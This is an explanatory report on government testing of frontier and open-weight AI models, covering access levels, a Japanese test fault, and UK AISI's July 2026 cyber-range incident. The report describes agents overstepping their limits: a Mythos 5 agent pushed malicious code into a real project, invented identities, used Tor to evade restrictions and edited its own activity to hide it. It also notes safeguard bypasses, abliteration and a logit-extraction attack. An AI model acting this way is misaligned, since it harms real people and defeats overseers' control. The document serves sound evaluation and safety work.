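| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Downloaded weights on its own cloud servers | None; refusal training left in place |
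| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Without using the developers' own services | None described; no elicitation specific to each model |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Before the planned release of the weights; host not named | None described |

All four were essentially black-box tests. The testers gave the models tasks and scored what the models did, as they would have with a closed model. This makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

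CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that people who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, for example by abliteration, which removes the internal pattern behind refusals. CAISI didn't test a version altered in this way. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

For hacking, this omission probably made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests exploits of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Removing refusals therefore couldn't have raised its score on those tasks much. CAISI also treated the American models the same way, turning off their outer filters but leaving their refusal training in place.

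The omission matters more for biology. GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions, and CAISI measured whether it complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. The report's other science tests cover general knowledge and reasoning. Readers therefore can't tell how much useful help with a pathogen the model could give after someone removed its refusals. CAISI could find out by running a copy without refusals on its private biology questions and having experts mark the answers.

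In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step network attack, then stalled. The institute couldn't tell from this whether the model lacked a hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. Because the weights are public, testers could fine-tune the model on tasks like the one where it stalled and see whether it got further. UK AISI said its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. It also said that some of its Model Transparency team's research requires access to weights, so the institute does work on models' internals, though not in this evaluation.

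None of these published accounts describes a search for backdoors either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists possible backdoors in adversaries' systems among the things the renamed center will assess. When a model's weights are open, the center can at least use gradients and activations to look for backdoors, though I know of no method that could show a model has none.

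### Kimi K3 and the days before release

A government can't download a model's weights until the developer publishes them, and after that nobody can recall the copies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was unusual because people could use it before they could download it. Moonshot made it available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July.

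UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

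The single success is strong evidence, and publishing the weights could only make the capability easier to use. The zero out of 41 is much weaker evidence because it came from a limited set of tests on a model that nobody outside Moonshot had yet been able to fine-tune freely. UK AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were public.

### Having the weights doesn't fix a bad test

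In 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, came close to badly underestimating the open-weight model GLM-5.3. In the institute's test on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, the model averaged 0.61 out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The testers found the fault by reading the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an attack, so it couldn't have earned any points. They changed three settings for how the testing software handled the model's reasoning so that, for example, the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. GLM-5.3's average score rose to 8.34, nearly 14 times the first result, and on seven tasks it built an attack that could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 gained much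 less from the same changes, rising to 3.37.

The institute changed all three settings at once, so it couldn't tell which one mattered most. Its final score is close to Z.ai's figure of about 8.7. CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task. The test left out the browser's other defences, so a high score doesn't mean GLM-5.3 could break into a real browser. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen attacks on them in training.

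The safeguards on GLM-5.3 would have done little to prevent misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can check the result.

Access to the weights would not have revealed the fault in the Japanese test. A team could have removed GLM-5.3's refusals and recorded its activations, and still concluded that it was a poor hacker. The institute was suspicious partly because other reports had described the model as unusually capable. When only one government has tested a closed model, it may have no other results to compare with its own.

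## How much access is enough, and what it costs to give

Japan's testers had all of GLM-5.3's weights and still nearly missed what it could do, so deeper access doesn't guarantee a better test. The usual case for giving it to testers anyway has three premises:

1. False negatives are costly. A false negative is a test result that misses a dangerous capability.
2. Shallow access causes false negatives.
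3. Deeper access reduces them.

These three premises aren't quite enough to show that developers should give deeper access, because access also has drawbacks. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues argue for all four, but they say only that the benefits "might" outweigh the drawbacks.

### Do the premises hold?

The harm from a false negative depends partly on whether the developer can reverse the release. A developer can tighten the filters on a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. A correct warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and UK AISI has no power to stop a release.

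The second premise is well supported when refusals hide a capability, as they did with GPT-6 Astra's exploit writing. But a small token budget or faulty test software can hide a capability just as well, and log-probabilities won't fix either problem.

The evidence for the third premise gets thinner as access gets deeper. Helpful-only models remove refusals, an obstacle that testers can see. In UK AISI's auditing game, fine-tuning recovered hidden skills, but from models that researchers had built to hide them. The evidence for working with activations and gradients comes almost entirely from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Each further step in access therefore probably adds less certainty than the one before, while the developer's risk goes up.

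A made-up example shows how the fourth premise could be true or false. Suppose deeper access cuts the chance of missing a dangerous capability from 5% to 2% and raises the chance of a serious leak by 0.1 percentage points. If we ignore staff time, the access is worth giving unless a leak would do more than 30 times as much damage as a miss. If the access cuts the chance of a miss by only 0.1 percentage points, it is worth giving only if a leak would do less damage than a miss.

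Giving testers more access can leak trade secrets, and giving them less can cause them to miss a dangerous capability. Nobody knows the real figures for either risk. The developer bears the loss from a leak, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed capability, so a developer that decides alone will tend to give less access than would be best overall. Stolen weights are an exception because the thief gets a dangerous model, which harms both the developer and the public.

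### What a developer could lose

Log-probabilities seem harmless, but they can reveal part of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others on how this happens. Just before choosing a token, a model has computed a list of internal numbers, which we can call h. It multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, W, to get the logits, z, for every possible token:

z = W × h

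If h has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each answer comes with 100,000 logits that can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. A tester who collects 10,000 full sets of logits can count those ways to find the model's internal width, and can also learn a good deal about W from the same data.

The width is a trade secret, but the attack falls far short of stealing the model. W would hold 800 million numbers, or 0.08% of a model with a trillion weights. An API that returns only the few most likely tokens makes the attack harder. Access to activations and gradients could let a tester reconstruct more, and Charnock and colleagues say this might in principle include the weights themselves.

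They also describe other ways that access could go wrong:

- Testers who attack the safeguards end up with a collection of working bypasses, which would help criminals if it leaked.
- Testers who work with several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.
- A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to help with a real cyberattack.
- The developer has to find staff to set up the access and supervise it, and the people who know how may be busy with the launch.

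Giving government testers a copy of a model's weights creates a second place to steal them from. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing the weights from each site in a given year, their chance of stealing them from at least one is about 2%.

### Ways to give access without giving the model away

Developers can reduce these risks with ordinary precautions, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, and logs of what each tester did. Regulators of banks and medicines already inspect confidential material on company premises. There are three main options for deeper access to models, each with limits.

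With a **controlled interface**, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A tester might ask for the activations a certain layer produces as the model answers a question, and receive only those numbers. Somebody has to build the interface, and it can't protect information that can be inferred from the numbers it returns. The developer may also be able to see the tester's questions, which is a problem if the government needs to keep them secret.

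With **on-site work**, screened testers use the developer's machines in a supervised room. This works well for reading documents or transcripts, but less well for a government team that needs its own software, weeks of computing time and classified material.

A **secure enclave** is a sealed part of a computer that can run a program on data from both sides without letting either side read the other's. In principle, the developer could keep its weights secret and the government its questions. But Charnock and colleagues say that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time, and that such tools must handle large computations more efficiently before people can rely on them at scale. The efficiency problem would apply to a hacking test that uses 100 million tokens per attempt.

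All three protect the developer's property, but none stops the model from harming someone else during a test, a problem UK AISI had to deal with in July 2026.

### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

The institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

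UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do without them. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but not from the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which leaves one for GPT-5.6 Sol:

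| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It invented identities to win approval for the code and contacted real people directly. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

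GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. It also used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how often each model would misbehave, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A run that started on 28 July could therefore go wrong because of something that happened on 26 July.

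#### How it ended

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The attack took a long time to detect, although the response was fast. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline from the institute's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of the main attack. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and an agent that hadn't used Tor might have continued longer.

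UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a sealed environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. It published its account on 4 August, a day after telling OpenAI.

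#### Why the agents did it

UK AISI says the agents went out of bounds because they were trying to finish the task. In some runs, a prompt it had misconfigured led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior.

The prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and some systems that they weren't, but not how they could use the internet. That omission is one of five possible contributing factors listed in the technical report, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and said it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Willison was most surprised by the lack of network restrictions, and found what the agents then did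 "entirely unsurprising". UK AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

UK AISI researchers later recreated the evaluation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will hold back once it has enough information to conclude that people are real.

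#### What the incident does to the argument about access

The incident did not require UK AISI to have access to weights, gradients or fine-tuning. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, access to a model with its classifiers switched off still counts as black-box. The danger came from a capable agent with an open network connection, and withholding log-probabilities would not have reduced it. Charnock and colleagues' list of the drawbacks of giving access, published six months before the incident, covers leaks, misuse by people and staff time, but not accidents caused by the model.

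Leaving the classifiers on might have blocked some of the attacks, but it would also have blocked much of the hacking the institute wanted to measure.

The problem also arose in private testing. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real systems from a private evaluator's test environment. OpenAI reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular because the site had the same name as a fictional target. In both cases, someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

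### What testers and developers changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could then resume most of its work. It had lost about two months of its most demanding cyber tests because of the accident.

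Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models too. It had resumed them by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now asks everyone who tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Run the agent in a sandbox that connects only to the model's API. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes out of bounds.
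- Before the test, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment. In the incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July, the prompt wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, which may have made it doubt that the systems it found were real.
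- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it breaks the limits.

OpenAI said on 4 August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and how quickly testers report incidents. It did not announce new rules.

American agencies followed in October with voluntary guidance on test environments. They warned against relying only on other AI systems to monitor a model, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Earlier that month, METR's president had told Congress that developers relied almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring.

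#### Effects on the tests

Some of these changes also make test results more reliable. Failing a task that has no solution isn't evidence that a model lacks ability, so checking that each task can be solved removes a source of false negatives as well as protecting the public.

Others make it harder to rule out a capability. A real attacker can download any tool from the internet. Testers can load tools into the sandbox in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. They can also have other AI models simulate the internet, as UK AISI did with Astra, but Astra often noticed that the environment might be fake. A monitor that stops runs by mistake lowers a model's score just as refusals do, unless testers record those runs separately.

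The new rules also give testers a reason to ask for more access. Access to a model's full reasoning makes the test safer, because testers can't monitor that reasoning if the developer withholds it or supplies only patchy summaries.

The requirement to discuss internet access with Anthropic gives the developer some say over how realistically governments can test its model, which is a drawback for them. After July, though, it would be hard to argue that the developer should have no say.

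### Three levels of access

"How much access is enough?" is easier to answer if testers and developers agree on what they are counting. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine the depth of access with information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers; custom loss functions |
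| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, potentially dangerous topics left in, subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing more | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the agent software |
| Developer's own results | Statements about its tests, including any conflicting results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
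| Safeguards | What they are, how they work and how well they perform | Nothing more | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

The information in the table can change what a test result means. If a model fails a set of virology questions and the developer says it removed virology papers from the training data, it becomes more likely that the model failed because it can't answer them. If the developer estimates that some of those papers got past its filters, testers know which topics to try next.

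A short statement from the developer can also help. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. METR couldn't check this, but if OpenAI had seen much higher scores, it would have had to say so or mislead METR. Full transcripts of the developer's tests would be better, since testers could see whether failures came from the model or from a poor set-up.

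Governments have received some information of this kind, but published sources cover much more of what they learned about safeguards than about training data. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

Developers can partly substitute one kind of access for another. A developer that can offer only a short test could provide log-probabilities, so that testers need fewer queries. Extra documents are less useful in a short test, because testers don't have time to read them. Some kinds of access have no substitute. For example, backdoors would remain very hard to find through queries alone, even if testers had the full training data.

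The levels work better as a checklist than as a grade. By mid-2026, UK AISI could see live feedback from OpenAI's classifiers, which belongs in AL2. But its week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 was shorter than AL1 calls for, whatever else Anthropic gave it. A report that said only "AL2 access" would hide this difference, so testers should still list what they received.

Charnock and colleagues also describe AL1 inconsistently. They write that testers at this level have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but their table lists a minimum of 20 business days (four weeks), the same as for AL2. Elsewhere in the paper, they associate those problems with periods of three weeks or less.

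### Do the levels match the EU code of practice?

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code doesn't list what that includes, but it offers three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

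The first match, between AL1 and best practice, is the least secure. Best practice means what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. Black-box access before release fits this definition, but a test period of twenty business days doesn't, since known test periods have been closer to one week. Charnock and colleagues take the twenty-day figure from the code, so AL1 combines what developers do with what they should do under the code.

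Under the code, evaluators who monitor a model after release should get versions with few safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that the same requirement should apply before release, arguing that the risks and costs are similar. This is reasonable, but a developer could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret.

For AL2, they point out that developers have already offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling. But some of their examples date from 2022 and 2023 and show only that developers offered these features at some point, not that a developer has let outsiders fine-tune its most capable unreleased model on dangerous material. The third match is easier to defend, because AL3's white-box access goes beyond current practice.

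Charnock and colleagues present all of this as their own reading of the code, which is open to interpretation. They add that following best practice, or even the state of the art, isn't necessarily enough to comply with it. Whether a developer gives testers AL1 or less, the level of access alone doesn't establish whether it has met its obligations.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The code covers what developers give to outside evaluators. Separately, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate EU-wide risks from them, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

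The Office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Its request must give reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can also request anything the developer's own employees can access, so its formal powers cover everything in AL3.

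Because the Office needs one of those two grounds, Article 92 is better suited to investigating a particular model than to testing every new one before release. There is no public record of the Office using it to test a model. The Office's evaluation unit is also so small that, even if it demanded access to a model's gradients, it may not be able to make much use of them for some time.

### What the US framework offers

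In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) described the finished framework as a way to test models' hacking abilities.

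Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the American maximum roughly equals the European code's usual minimum. The American wording, "up to", allows for much less time.

In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders don't know whether the government gets helpful-only versions, raw reasoning or fine-tuning. If the framework covers only hacking, access for biology tests would depend on CAISI's separate agreements with developers.

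It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government had used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that expects the government to block a launch has a strong reason to provide whatever testers ask for, although no public document specifies what they are entitled to request.

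CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing. A hostile state may know things about weapons or software flaws that aren't public. Government experts with similar knowledge could check how much a model adds to it, which other testers can't do.

To run classified tests on a closed model, either the developer has to put a copy on a classified system, which creates another copy of the weights to protect, or the government has to bring its questions to a system the developer runs, which exposes them to more people. NIST's announcement doesn't specify which option CAISI uses. Secrecy also makes the results harder to check, because outside researchers can't look for mistakes like the one in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3.

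### Britain's lack of a statute

UK AISI has received some of the deepest access on public record without any legal right to it. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

The latest official steps are towards standards rather than a statute. On 22 September 2026, the Prime Minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed three weeks later. The institute plans to help developers establish good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".
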